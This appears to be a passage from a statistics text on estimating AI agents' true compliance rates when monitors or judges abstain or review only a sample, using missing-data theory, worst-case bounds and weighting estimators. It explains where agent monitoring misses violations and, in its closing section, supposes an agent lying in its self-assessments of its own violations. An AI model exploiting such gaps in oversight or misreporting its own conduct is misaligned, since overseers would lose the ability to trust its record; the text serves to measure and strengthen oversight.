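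In that example, the verdicts are missing at random, provided the log records which actions involved attack code. If the judge also refused violations more often than legitimate tests of the same kind, the verdicts would be missing not at random. They are not missing completely at random in either case. An analyst can often show this from the log alone by comparing refusal rates across recorded features. A refusal rate of 60% in one group and zero in another shows that the verdicts are not missing completely at random, although equal rates would not prove that they are.

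Even technical failures can depend on what the agent did. An agent stuck in a loop may send so many requests that it exceeds the judge's rate limit, and looping agents may also break more rules. Refusals don't always indicate harm. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a filter stopped 26 runs in which agents were working on questions from general tests of AI assistants.

Qu and colleagues simulated the not-at-random case by picking some questions and deleting every wrong answer to them. If models get 60% of answers right on every question and half of the questions are affected, 75% of the remaining answers are right. Their method still recovered the ranking of the models well, because many models answer each question and each model answers many questions, so the remaining answers carry information about the missing ones. An action in a company's log, by contrast, usually happens once, with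 one agent and one judge. Recovering a ranking also doesn't ensure accurate compliance rates, since a bias that affects every model equally changes their rates but not their order.

### Whether missing verdicts hide more violations

A direct test of whether judges abstain more on violations would require the true label of every item, including those without a verdict. Researchers could then compare abstention rates between violations and compliant actions of similar difficulty. Comparisons between models are weaker evidence, and the two available here support opposite conclusions.

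In the BLINDSPOT results, the share of indeterminate runs rises or stays level as the rate of unsafe completions rises, from 2% for each of the four safest models to 5% for the two least safe. This is probably because weaker models both mishandle tools and give in to manipulation. If so, an analyst could remove much of the bias by computing rates separately for each model.

The results of Okamoto and colleagues suggest the opposite. The six most compliant models failed to yield a vendor recommendation in 4.5% of trials on average, compared with 1.4% for the six least compliant. Nemotron accounts for much of this gap, but not all. An agent that hesitates to recommend a prohibited vendor may recommend none, in which case the missing trials would reflect caution.

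An action can also be hard to judge without being harmful. A judge that abstains when its confidence is low will tend to skip items it would have got wrong, which could be violations that look innocent or innocent actions that look like violations. Only skipping the violations would make the reviewed-only compliance rate too high.

### How abstaining makes a judge look more accurate

A selective classifier is a system that may decline to answer. It usually abstains on any item for which its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of items answered) and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers risk (the error rate on answered items). The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting risk against coverage.

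Suppose two judges each grade the same 1,000 records, starting with the ones they are most confident about:

| Records answered | Coverage | Judge A's errors | Judge A's risk | Judge B's errors | Judge B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | 6 | 1.0% |
| 850 | 85% | 37 | 4.4% | 21 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82 | 8.2% | 50 | 5.0% |

Judge B is better than judge A at every level of coverage. But if one vendor runs judge A at 60% coverage and another runs judge B on everything, the first can advertise 98% accuracy and the second only 95%, so a buyer who doesn't see the coverage figures will choose the worse judge.

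Raising the threshold to make a judge's verdicts more accurate can also make the compliance rate less accurate. Suppose 1,000 records are sorted by how easy judge A finds them, with 6 violations among the easiest 600, 15 among the next 250 and 45 among the hardest 150. True compliance is 93.4%. Setting aside the judge's own errors, a stricter threshold that cuts coverage from 85% to 60% moves the reviewed-only rate further from the true rate, from 97.5% to 99.0%.

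Coverage can vary widely with the choice of confidence threshold. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 of the records that Wang and colleagues gave it, medium for 55 and low for 2. Coverage would have been 98% if Claude had abstained only when its confidence was low, and 40% if it had answered only when its confidence was high.

Comparing whole curves avoids the problem, but an outsider often sees a judge at only one threshold. A common alternative is to give each abstention a fixed penalty and add it to the penalty for errors. This produces a single number, but someone has to decide how many abstentions are as bad as one error, and that choice can change how the judges rank.

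### The score a judge would have had

Choe and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty for abstaining by treating each abstention as a missing answer. They estimate the score the classifier would have had if it had answered every item, which they call its *counterfactual score*. This score doesn't depend on the abstention threshold, so two judges that differ only in how readily they abstain get the same score.

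In one of their simulations, classifier A answered 55% of items and got 86% of those right, while classifier B answered 62% and got 81% right. A's lead of 5 points would grow to 12 if both had to answer everything, because A would still score 86% but B would fall to 74%. B's figures imply that it would have been right on only about 63% of the items it skipped.

They also compared two image classifiers that differed only in their thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5. The stricter one's coverage was 20 percentage points lower, and it scored 0.06 higher on the images it answered. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in counterfactual scores was −0.005 to 0.018, which includes the true difference of zero.

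The right measure depends on what happens after an abstention. The counterfactual score suits a company that may later use the hidden answers, for example by switching off the abstain option when no human reviewer is available. Choe and colleagues contrast it with an earlier measure that does nearly the reverse, giving a classifier credit when it abstains on items it would have got wrong. That measure makes more sense if every abstention goes to a person.

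### Why every kind of item needs some answers

Estimating the counterfactual score requires the scores to be missing at random, meaning that for a given item, whether the classifier abstains is independent of whether its answer would have been right. Choe and colleagues show that this holds automatically when the test data are independent of the data used to train the classifier. The classifier has no access to the correct answer, so whether it abstains can depend only on the item and on chance.

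The argument also applies to a judge of agent actions, but here "the item" means everything the judge read, which may be a transcript of many thousands of words. An analyst who adjusts only for the tool used and the length of the session holds much less constant. Two sessions with the same tool and length can differ in how suspicious they look, and that difference may affect both whether the judge abstains and what verdict it gives.

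The method's other requirement, that every kind of item has some chance of an answer, is called positivity, and the formula shows why it matters. If items fall into types, then

counterfactual score = sum over types of (share of all items of that type) × (average score on the answered items of that type).

Suppose a judge receives 800 records of file edits and 200 of encoded scripts. It answers 760 of the file edits, with 95% accuracy, and 40 of the scripts, with 60% accuracy. Its accuracy on answered records is about 93%. Its counterfactual accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%.

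If the judge never answers a script, the second average doesn't exist. The judge's accuracy on scripts could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its counterfactual accuracy could be anything from 76% to 96%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

A judge with a fixed threshold violates positivity, since it always abstains when its confidence in an answer is below the threshold. The image classifiers with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 did this, but the estimate was still right, probably because the method could extrapolate from similar images on which the classifiers were slightly more confident. An auditor can't rely on this, because checking the extrapolation requires the hidden answers, which Choe and colleagues had but an auditor usually doesn't.

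Choe and colleagues suggest that a policy may have to enforce positivity for safety-critical uses. For example, an auditor could require the judge to answer a random 5% of the items it would otherwise abstain on. The score can then be estimated, but the estimate may be imprecise. Five percent of 200 scripts is 10 answers, and if 6 are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on scripts runs from about 26% to 88%. To get more precision from the available answers, they use a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the scores with a model of the abstentions.

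### What a forced answer is worth

Unlike a compliance rate, which measures the agent, the counterfactual score measures the judge. Forcing a judge to answer shows what verdict it would have given, but that verdict may be little better than a guess if the record doesn't contain the evidence needed to decide.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support agent. The correct verdict was always known, because 100 runs were clean and the other 300 each had one deliberately inserted fault. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For 200 of the faults, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, the reply was identical to the one in the clean version of the run. The judge had no way to detect these faults, but it still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type.

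The judge flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often, so that result does not show partial detection. It flagged 33% of all 100 clean runs, so it would have reported 67% compliance for an agent that had done nothing wrong. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step and showed it the full record, it caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of the clean runs. The first judge therefore should not give the missing verdicts an auditor would want from it. The remedy is to provide a fuller record and better instructions rather than force an answer.

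Other judges also give confident verdicts without the evidence they need. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, asked 26 models to score answers to questions about images on a scale such as 1 to 10. They then removed the evidence, replacing the image with a black rectangle and the question with blank text, and measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall:

(original score − new score) / (original score − 1).

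A rise in the score counts as zero. A judge that detects the missing evidence should have a value close to 1. Among models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.99 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.20. For an answer that originally scored 9, a value of 0.20 means the score fell only to 7.4, even though the judge had access to neither the question nor the image.

A judge that answers everything gives a company 100% coverage, but some of its verdicts may contain no information about what the agent did, so a low abstention rate is not in itself a sign of quality. An auditor can test for such verdicts as Lee and colleagues did, by giving the judge records with the decisive evidence removed and counting how often it still returns a verdict.

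## How far the reported rate can be from the truth

The violation rate among reviewed actions is lower than the true rate by (1 − c) × (u − v), where c is coverage, u is the violation rate among unreviewed actions, and v is the rate among reviewed ones. This holds regardless of why verdicts are missing. If 10% of the hypothetical company's 1,000 unreviewed actions were violations, the error would be 0.9 percentage points.

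### Judging the size of the error

NCES's *Statistical Standards* for US education surveys suggests comparing such a bias with the standard error (the typical size of chance error) and with the reported figure. The standard error of a 1% rate based on 9,000 verdicts is about 0.1 percentage points, so the bias is almost nine times as large. The bias is also 90% of the reported violation rate.

Raising coverage doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Suppose the company's reviewers go back to the 1,000 unreviewed actions, which include 100 violations, and judge the 500 easiest, finding 5 violations. Coverage rises to 95%, and the reviewed-only violation rate is still 1%, since 95 of 9,500 verdicts are violations. But the remaining 500 actions include 95 violations, a rate of 19%, so the error is 0.05 × (0.19 − 0.01), which is again 0.9 points.

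Surveys give some idea of how large the difference between u and v can be. *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (National Research Council, 2013) cites a Belgian health survey with a 61.4% response rate. Its estimate of poor health was 19% lower than the census figure, which covered 96.5% of people. If the census figure is correct, the formula implies that nonrespondents were about 1.6 times as likely to report poor health as respondents. The same ratio at the hypothetical company would mean a 1.6% violation rate among unreviewed actions and an error of only 0.06 percentage points. A rate of 10% or 30% therefore requires much stronger selection than in the Belgian survey. That is plausible if reviewers skip actions that look ambiguous or dangerous, but much less so if most verdicts are missing because of timeouts.

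### The error as a correlation

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the same error in a way that makes it possible to compare a large biased data set with a small random sample. As before, R is 1 for an action with a verdict, Y is 1 for a violation, and both are otherwise 0. The reviewed-only violation rate is the average of R × Y divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true rate, which is the average of Y, gives the covariance of R and Y divided by coverage, for which Meng writes f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The result is

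reviewed-only rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being reviewed and being a violation, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however the verdicts went missing, provided the recorded ones are correct.

With a 10% violation rate among the unreviewed actions, the calculation goes as follows:

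1. There are 190 violations among 10,000 actions, so the true rate is 0.019 and σ = √(0.019 × 0.981) = 0.1365.
2. Ninety actions are both reviewed and violations, so the covariance is 0.009 − 0.9 × 0.019 = −0.0081.
3. The standard deviation of R is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so ρ = −0.0081 / (0.3 × 0.1365), or about −0.20.
4. The quantity factor is √(0.1/0.9), or about 0.333.
5. Multiplying the three factors gives −0.009, the same 0.9 points as before. The minus sign means that the reviewed-only violation rate is too low.

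Rare outcomes limit how strong a correlation can be, so Meng warns against judging a correlation of −0.20 by ordinary standards, which might make it seem weak. Even if all 190 violations were among the unreviewed actions, the correlation would be only −0.42.

Meng measures how informative the 9,000 verdicts are by finding the size of a random sample with the same expected squared error. For a random sample of m actions from a very large log, that error is σ²/m. Setting it equal to 0.009² gives m = 0.0186 / 0.000081, or about 230. Allowing for the log's size of 10,000 actions lowers this to about 225. The company would have learned as much about its compliance rate by judging 230 randomly chosen actions, as long as reviewers reached a verdict on every one. If 30% of the unreviewed actions are violations, the equivalent random sample is only about 45 actions.

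More traffic doesn't increase this number. With 10 million actions in the same proportions, coverage and correlation stay the same, so 9 million verdicts are also worth about 230. But the result looks more precise. The usual 95% confidence interval for compliance runs from 98.8% to 99.2% with 9,000 verdicts, and from 98.99% to 99.01% with 9 million. Neither includes the true rate of 98.1%. Meng describes this as a paradox of big data, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

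An auditor can't calculate ρ from the verdicts alone, since every action with a verdict has R = 1. Researchers can calculate it only when they learn the truth from another source, such as an election result. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

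### Vaccination surveys in 2021

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign also made this kind of error measurable, because US authorities counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the count kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. By late May it put the share of adults with at least one dose at 70%, when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 percentage points too high. The smallest, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per round, but its 95% confidence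 intervals included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Even if the CDC count was off by 5%, the survey's error in May was between 14 and 20 percentage points.

A tiny correlation was enough to cause this. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) gives median values of 0.0079 for the correlation, 33 for the quantity factor and 0.49 for the standard deviation in the Facebook survey between February and mid-May 2021. Their product is 0.128, an error of about 13 points. The quantity factor was so large because only about one adult in a thousand responded each week. At the hypothetical company, which reviews nine actions in ten, the factor is a hundred times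 smaller, so a correlation 25 times stronger produces an error of less than one point. High coverage helps keep a compliance rate accurate but can't guarantee it.

Random selection doesn't fully protect against bias either. Yang and colleagues found that in India, about 25,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. A telephone survey there chose people at random and got about 2,700 responses a week, but these were only as accurate as a random sample of 9, probably because people who declined to take part differed from those who agreed. An auditor who draws actions at random will have the same problem if reviewers abstain on the hard ones.

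In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied on behalf of the Facebook survey. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but objected that Meng's identity leaves out wrong answers. If some respondents said they were vaccinated when they were not, the calculated correlation mixes that error with the effect of who responded. Similarly, an auditor who finds that AI agents' reported compliance rate was 3 points too high can't tell from the identity whether the monitor skipped violations or read them and marked them compliant. These two faults need different repairs.

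### False trends and rankings

Reinhart and Tibshirani also argued that the survey's main purpose was to detect changes, and that it could still do so if its bias stayed roughly constant. A company can make the same argument if its compliance rate is always too high by the same amount. The argument fails if the company's review practices change, or if the company compares agents that reviewers treat differently.

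Suppose agent A takes 10,000 actions a month. Of these, 9,000 are easy to judge and include 50 violations, and 1,000 are hard to judge and include 200 violations. Reviewers judge every easy action. In January they also judge a random 800 of the hard ones, but by June they are busier and judge only 200. Agent B has the same mix of work but commits more violations, 60 among its easy actions and 260 among its hard ones. Its reviewers judge every easy action and 200 of the hard ones.

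| | Coverage | Violations found | Reported compliance | True compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, January | 98% | 210 | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Agent A, June | 92% | 90 | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Agent B, January | 92% | 112 | 98.8% | 96.8% |

Agent A's reported violation rate falls by more than half between January and June, although its behaviour is unchanged. The reported rate could have fallen even if the agent's behaviour had become worse. If its violations among hard actions had risen from 200 to 300, true compliance would have fallen to 96.5%, but the company would have reported 98.8%, which is still higher than in January. In the January comparison, agent B appears safer than agent A, even though agent A is safer on both easy and hard actions.

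An analyst can correct these figures if the log records which actions are hard. If it doesn't, the verdicts are missing not at random. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks language models by people's preferences between their answers, notes that when data are missing in this way, the true ranking may be impossible to recover from the observed data. Its method therefore assumes that data are missing at random.

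A trend can also mislead when review practices stay the same. Suppose reviewers always give a verdict on 95% of compliant actions and 50% of violations. If the true violation rate rises from 1% to 4%, the reported rate rises from 0.53% to 2.15%, an increase of 1.6 percentage points instead of 3. The bias grows because there are more violations for reviewers to skip. Bradley and colleagues similarly note that a growing correlation in the surveys did not necessarily mean that people's willingness to respond had changed.

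Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey measured week-to-week changes in US vaccination rates far better than levels. Its estimates of the weekly change were as accurate as those from a random sample of about 10,000 people, with a median error of 0.7 points, while its estimates of the level were only as accurate as those from a random sample of 15. But Bradley and colleagues found that the survey clearly overstated how fast vaccination was rising. The two findings are compatible because small errors in the same direction add up. Over the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied, the CDC figure rose by 46 points and the survey's estimate by 56. Similarly, a company with biased figures could detect a sudden jump in violations and still be wrong about whether its agents had improved over a year.

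Bias can also change direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with the true vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 underestimated the rate, while most of the later ones overestimated it. Comparing an early survey with a late one would probably have exaggerated the increase.

Rankings are least reliable when the rates being ranked are close together. In March 2021 the Facebook survey's ranking of US states by vaccination rate had a correlation of 0.31 with the CDC's, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. By May the correlation was 0.78. Reinhart and Tibshirani explain that few people were eligible for vaccination in March, so the states had similar rates. Their simulations suggest that even an unbiased random sample of 20,000 people would have produced a correlation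 of barely 0.5 in March. Two agents with reported compliance of 99.0% and 98.8% are similarly hard to rank, and a modest difference in how reviewers treat them is enough to reverse their order.

### Worst-case bounds

The size of the error can't be calculated from Meng's identity, because ρ is unknown. The economist Charles Manski asks what the data establish without any assumption about the missing part. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he starts from the true violation rate, which is the weighted average c × v + (1 − c) × u. The log shows c and v but not u, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The true violation rate must therefore lie between c × v and c × v + (1 − c).

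For the hypothetical company, the lower limit on the violation rate is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and the upper limit is 0.9% + 10%, or 10.9%. Compliance is therefore between 89.1%, if every unreviewed action was a violation, and 99.1%, if they were all compliant. Any rate in this range is consistent with the log.

The width of the bounds is 1 − c, the share of actions without a verdict. More data of the same kind can't narrow them, because each new batch of 10,000 actions includes another 1,000 unreviewed ones. Manski distinguishes this uncertainty from chance error, which a larger sample reduces. Judging the actions that have no verdict does narrow the bounds, at this company by one percentage point for every hundred actions judged.

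The bounds are subject to chance error when the log is itself a sample. If the company wants to know only how its agents behaved that month, the 10,000 actions are the whole population and the bounds need no adjustment. If it wants to estimate how the agents behave in general, both bounds are uncertain, and a simple method is to move each one outward by 1.96 standard errors. The lower bound, 0.891, is the share of all actions that reviewers judged compliant, so its standard error is √(0.891 × 0.109 / 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The upper bound, 0.991, has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The range becomes 88.5% to 99.3%.

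With a sample of 1,000 actions in the same proportions, the range would be 87.2% to 99.7%, and with 10 million it would be 89.1% to 99.1% again. These calculations treat actions as independent, but actions from the same session often succeed or fail together, which makes the chance error larger.

Whether such bounds are narrow enough to be useful depends on the decision. If a customer's contract requires 85% compliance, the company has shown that it meets the requirement, whatever the unreviewed actions contain. If the contract requires 99.5%, the company has failed even in the best case. The answer depends on the missing verdicts only if the requirement is between 89.1% and 99.1%. Statisticians have long complained that such bounds are too wide. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Manski recounts that Cochran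 later dismissed its results as too large to be useful.

Bounds also show when the data can't support a comparison. Agent A's compliance rate was between 95.9% and 97.9% in January and between 91.1% and 99.1% in June, so it could have risen or fallen. Agent B's January range, 90.9% to 98.9%, contains all of agent A's range for that month, so the reports don't establish which agent is safer either.

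Knowing why verdicts are missing can narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV rates in Malawi, separates test results lost through careless data collection from those missing for reasons that might relate to infection. Suppose a server fault at the company dropped 400 of the 1,000 unreviewed actions at random. The other 9,600 actions are a random sample of the month's total, and 600 of them have no verdict. Apart from chance error, compliance lies between 92.8% and 99.1%.

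A company can also narrow the bounds by assigning actions to reviewers at random. Suppose one reviewer gives a verdict on 95% of the actions assigned to her and marks 2% of all her assigned actions as violations, which puts compliance between 93% and 98%. Another gives a verdict on 90% and marks 3% of all his assigned actions as violations, which puts it between 87% and 97%. Because of the random assignment, the true rate should be about the same for both groups, so it has to lie where the two ranges overlap, between 93% and 97%. Manski illustrates this method with patients of different doctors. The assumption that the groups are alike is harder to defend there, because patients don't choose their doctors at random.

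Records of unreviewed actions may still contain useful information. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses language models to read records such as customer-service chats that have no customer rating, and tightens the bounds on the average rating with the results. The method allows for readings that are biased or pure noise.

### When unreviewed actions are at least as risky

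An auditor may not want to guess the violation rate among unreviewed actions but still be confident that it is at least as high as the rate among reviewed ones (u ≥ v). The true violation rate is then at least v, or 1%, so compliance is at most 99.0%. This assumption makes the company's reported rate an upper bound rather than an estimate. The lower bound stays at 89.1%.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) uses an assumption of this kind for Illinois early in the pandemic, when only about 0.5% of people there had been tested. With no assumption about the rest, the infection rate could have been almost anything. But doctors mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near someone infected, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. That assumption, combined with allowances for inaccurate tests,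 lowered the upper limit on the infection rate from nearly 100% to about 52%, while the lower limit stayed at 0.1%.

The assumption was powerful in Illinois because it ruled out high infection rates among the people nobody had tested. At the hypothetical company, it rules out only violation rates below 1% among the unreviewed actions and leaves everything from 1% to 100% possible. The opposite assumption, that unreviewed actions are at most as risky as reviewed ones, would remove nearly all the uncertainty:

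| Assumption about the 1,000 unreviewed actions | Violations in all 10,000 actions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 to 1,090 | 89.1% to 99.1% |
| At least as risky as reviewed actions | 100 to 1,090 | 89.1% to 99.0% |
| At most as risky as reviewed actions | 90 to 100 | 99.0% to 99.1% |
| Equally risky | 100 | 99.0% |

A company that calls its 99.0% a cautious figure is relying on the assumption in the third row. Simply publishing the figure relies on the assumption in the fourth row, a form of missingness at random, which Manski considers rarely credible for data that nobody collected through a controlled experiment. His Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds, as the table does, so that readers can stop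 at the last assumption they accept.

One assumption may not suit all unreviewed actions. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 were routine actions that the company exempted from review, and a judge abstained on the other 400. An auditor might assume that the exempt actions are at most as risky as the reviewed ones, and that the abstentions are at least as risky. There would then be between 0 and 6 violations among the exempt actions and between 4 and 400 among the abstentions, so compliance would be between 95.0% and 99.1%. The assumption about the exempt actions accounts for almost all of the narrowing of the range, but the company has no verdicts on those actions to check it against.

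## Correcting for known differences in review rates

Worst-case bounds are wide because they treat every unreviewed action as unknown, but an analyst often knows more than that. If a company picked actions for review at random within each kind of traffic and recorded the rates it used, the reviewed actions of each kind are a fair sample of the ones it skipped. The analyst can then estimate compliance over all actions, even if the company reviewed one kind at a hundred times the rate of another.

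### Counting each verdict for the actions it represents

The usual method is inverse probability weighting, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described in 1952. Each reviewed action counts for one divided by its chance of review. If a monitor reads a quarter of some traffic, each action it reads counts for four, itself and three others that the monitor skipped. Write π for an action's chance of review. As before, R is 1 for an action with a verdict and Y is 1 for a violation. For N actions,

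estimated violation rate = (1/N) × sum of (R × Y / π).

Weighting each reviewed action by the inverse of its chance of review gives the correct violation count on average, provided the verdicts are correct. A violation with a 25% chance of review adds 4 to the count a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average, the same as if reviewers had judged every action.

The 25% and 0.2% sampling rates in the example below come from Anthropic's April 2026 account of its monitoring. The other numbers are invented. Statisticians call a group of actions with its own review rate a stratum.

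| | First stratum | Second stratum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Review rate | 25% | 0.2% | |
| Verdicts | 250,000 | 2,000 | 252,000 |
| Violations found | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| Weight per verdict | 4 | 500 | |
| Estimated violations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Pooling the verdicts gives a violation rate of 270 out of 252,000, or 0.107%. Weighting them gives 11,000 out of 2,000,000, or 0.55%, about five times as high. The pooled rate almost entirely reflects the first stratum, which has half of the actions but 99% of the verdicts.

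The correction reduces precision. Each violation found in the second stratum represents 500, so if the sample had included 24 violations instead of 20, the estimate would have been 12,000 instead of 10,000. The standard error of this estimate is 1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000), or about 2,200 violations, compared with about 55 for the first stratum. The 95% confidence interval for the overall violation rate runs from roughly 0.33% to 0.77%. A simple random sample of about 4,400 actions would have given as precise an estimate as these 252,000 verdicts.

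If the company moved 10,000 reviews from the first stratum to the second, the standard error of the total would fall from about 2,200 to 900 without adding any reviews. A company that mainly wants to catch dangerous actions may have good reasons to concentrate its reviews in one stratum, but doing so can make its estimate of the number of violations less precise.

Precision is hardest to judge when the small sample contains no violations. The formula then gives an estimate of zero for the second stratum, and the usual standard error is also zero, even though a sample of 2,000 with no violations is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,500 violations in the stratum.

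### Working out the chance of review

The weights must reflect each action's actual chance of review, which may differ from the stated sampling rate. Anthropic's fuller monitor samples one kind of traffic at 25% but also reviews everything that the response-only monitor flags. A flagged action is therefore always reviewed, so its weight should be 1 rather than 4.

Suppose the first stratum contains 1,000 violations and the response-only monitor flags 600 of them. The fuller monitor reads those 600 and about 100 of the other 400. Multiplying all 700 by four gives 2,800 violations, nearly three times the true number. Weighting the flagged violations by 1 and the others by 4 gives 600 + 400 = 1,000, the correct total. An analyst can apply these weights only if the log records which actions the response-only monitor flagged.

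Counting sessions instead of actions also changes the weights. When a monitor samples exchanges independently at 25%, it has a 1 − 0.75^k chance of reading at least one exchange in a session of k exchanges. Each sampled session should be weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a session with two exchanges counts as about 2.3 sessions and one with twenty counts as about 1. These weights correct for the overrepresentation of long sessions in the sample, but the monitor must still be able to judge a whole session from the part it read.

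A sampling rate doesn't give a reliable weight if the company applies it inconsistently, as with the 0.02% rate in ai.rud.is's August summary. At exactly 0.02%, each verdict would represent 5,000 actions. If sampling had been switched off half the time, the correct average weight would be 10,000.

### When nobody set the chance of review

Many verdicts are missing even though nobody set a review rate, for example because a judge abstained or a busy reviewer picked which records to open. The analyst must then estimate the chance of review from recorded features such as the tool, the length of the session and the agent's permissions. With few features, the analyst can group similar actions and count the share reviewed in each group. If reviewers judged half of the shell commands, each judged command gets a weight of 2. With many features, the groups become too small to give reliable rates,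 so analysts usually fit a statistical model that predicts whether an action has a verdict.

Drawing actions for review at random within each stratum ensures that review is unrelated to violation within that stratum. When reviewers choose which actions to review, the analyst has to estimate each action's chance of review and assume that verdicts are missing at random given the recorded features.

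An outcome model predicts whether an action is a violation, rather than whether it has a verdict. The analyst fits the model to the reviewed actions, applies it to all actions, reviewed or not, and averages the predictions.

Both methods can solve the following example. Agents take 6,000 actions with ordinary permissions, of which 1% are violations, and 4,000 with administrator permissions, of which 10% are violations. The true violation rate is therefore 460 out of 10,000, or 4.6%. Reviewers judge 90% of the ordinary actions, finding 54 violations, and 30% of the administrator actions, finding 120. The reviewed-only violation rate is 174 out of 6,600, or 2.6%.

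Weighting gives an estimate of 54/0.9 + 120/0.3 = 460 violations. An outcome model that estimates the two violation rates from the verdicts also gives 460, from 1% of 6,000 plus 10% of 4,000. Weighting fails if the analyst misjudges how reviewers chose which actions to review, while the outcome model fails if the analyst misjudges which actions tend to be violations.

### Combining the two models

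A doubly robust estimator uses both models and needs only one of them to be correct. Let m(X) be the outcome model's predicted chance that an action with features X is a violation, and π(X) the estimated chance of review. Then

estimated violation rate = (1/N) × sum of [m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / π(X)].

The first term is the prediction for every action, reviewed or not. The second corrects those predictions using the difference between verdict and prediction for each action with a known verdict, weighted to represent the unreviewed actions too.

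If an outcome model wrongly predicts a 3% chance of violation for every action in the permissions example, it predicts 300 violations in total. Among the 5,400 reviewed ordinary actions, it predicts 162 violations, but reviewers found 54. Dividing the excess of 108 by the review rate of 0.9 gives a correction of −120. Among the 1,200 reviewed administrator actions, it predicts 36 violations, but reviewers found 120. Dividing the shortfall of 84 by the review rate of 0.3 gives a correction of +280. The corrected estimate is 300 − 120 + 280 = 460, which is the true number of violations.

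The analyst could instead have the right outcome model but wrongly assume that every action had a 66% chance of review. The outcome model's predictions then match the verdicts on average in both groups, so there is nothing to correct and the wrong weights do no harm. The table shows the estimated number of violations in each case:

| Outcome model | Chances of review | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
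|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 460 | 460 | 460 |
| Wrong | Right | 300 | 460 | 460 |
| Right | Wrong | 460 | 264 | 460 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 300 | 264 | 264 |

The algebra behind the table is short. Let m₀ and π₀ be the true chances of violation and of review for actions with given features. If verdicts are missing at random, the average error of the doubly robust estimate for those actions is

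(m − m₀) × (π − π₀) / π.

The two models' errors multiply, so the combined error is zero if either model is right and can be small when both are slightly wrong. For example, if the predicted chance of violation is off by 2 percentage points and the chance of review is estimated at 50% but is really 45%, the combined error is 0.2 percentage points.

Because the two models' errors are multiplied together, analysts can also use flexible machine-learning models, which learn slowly from data. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, cite the standard condition that each model's error should shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. With 10,000 actions, that threshold is 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, about the size of ordinary chance error. Analysts also fit the models on one part of the log and apply them to another, then swap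 the parts, so that a model is never used to correct verdicts it may have memorised.

When a company has set the review rates itself, its model of those rates is correct by design. A bad outcome model then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so it is safe to use features that nobody fully trusts. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It includes the kind of harm and a priority score for human review. With Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

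Those results concern misuse by people, and an agent's reports on its own violations could be less reliable. If such a flag marked 78% of the violations and 1% of the compliant actions in the second stratum of the earlier example, adding it to an outcome model would lower the standard error from about 2,200 violations to 1,800 with the same 2,000 verdicts. If the agent lied in every assessment and the flag carried no information, the standard error would stay at about 2,200 and the estimate would still be correct on average.

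### Actions that nobody ever reviews

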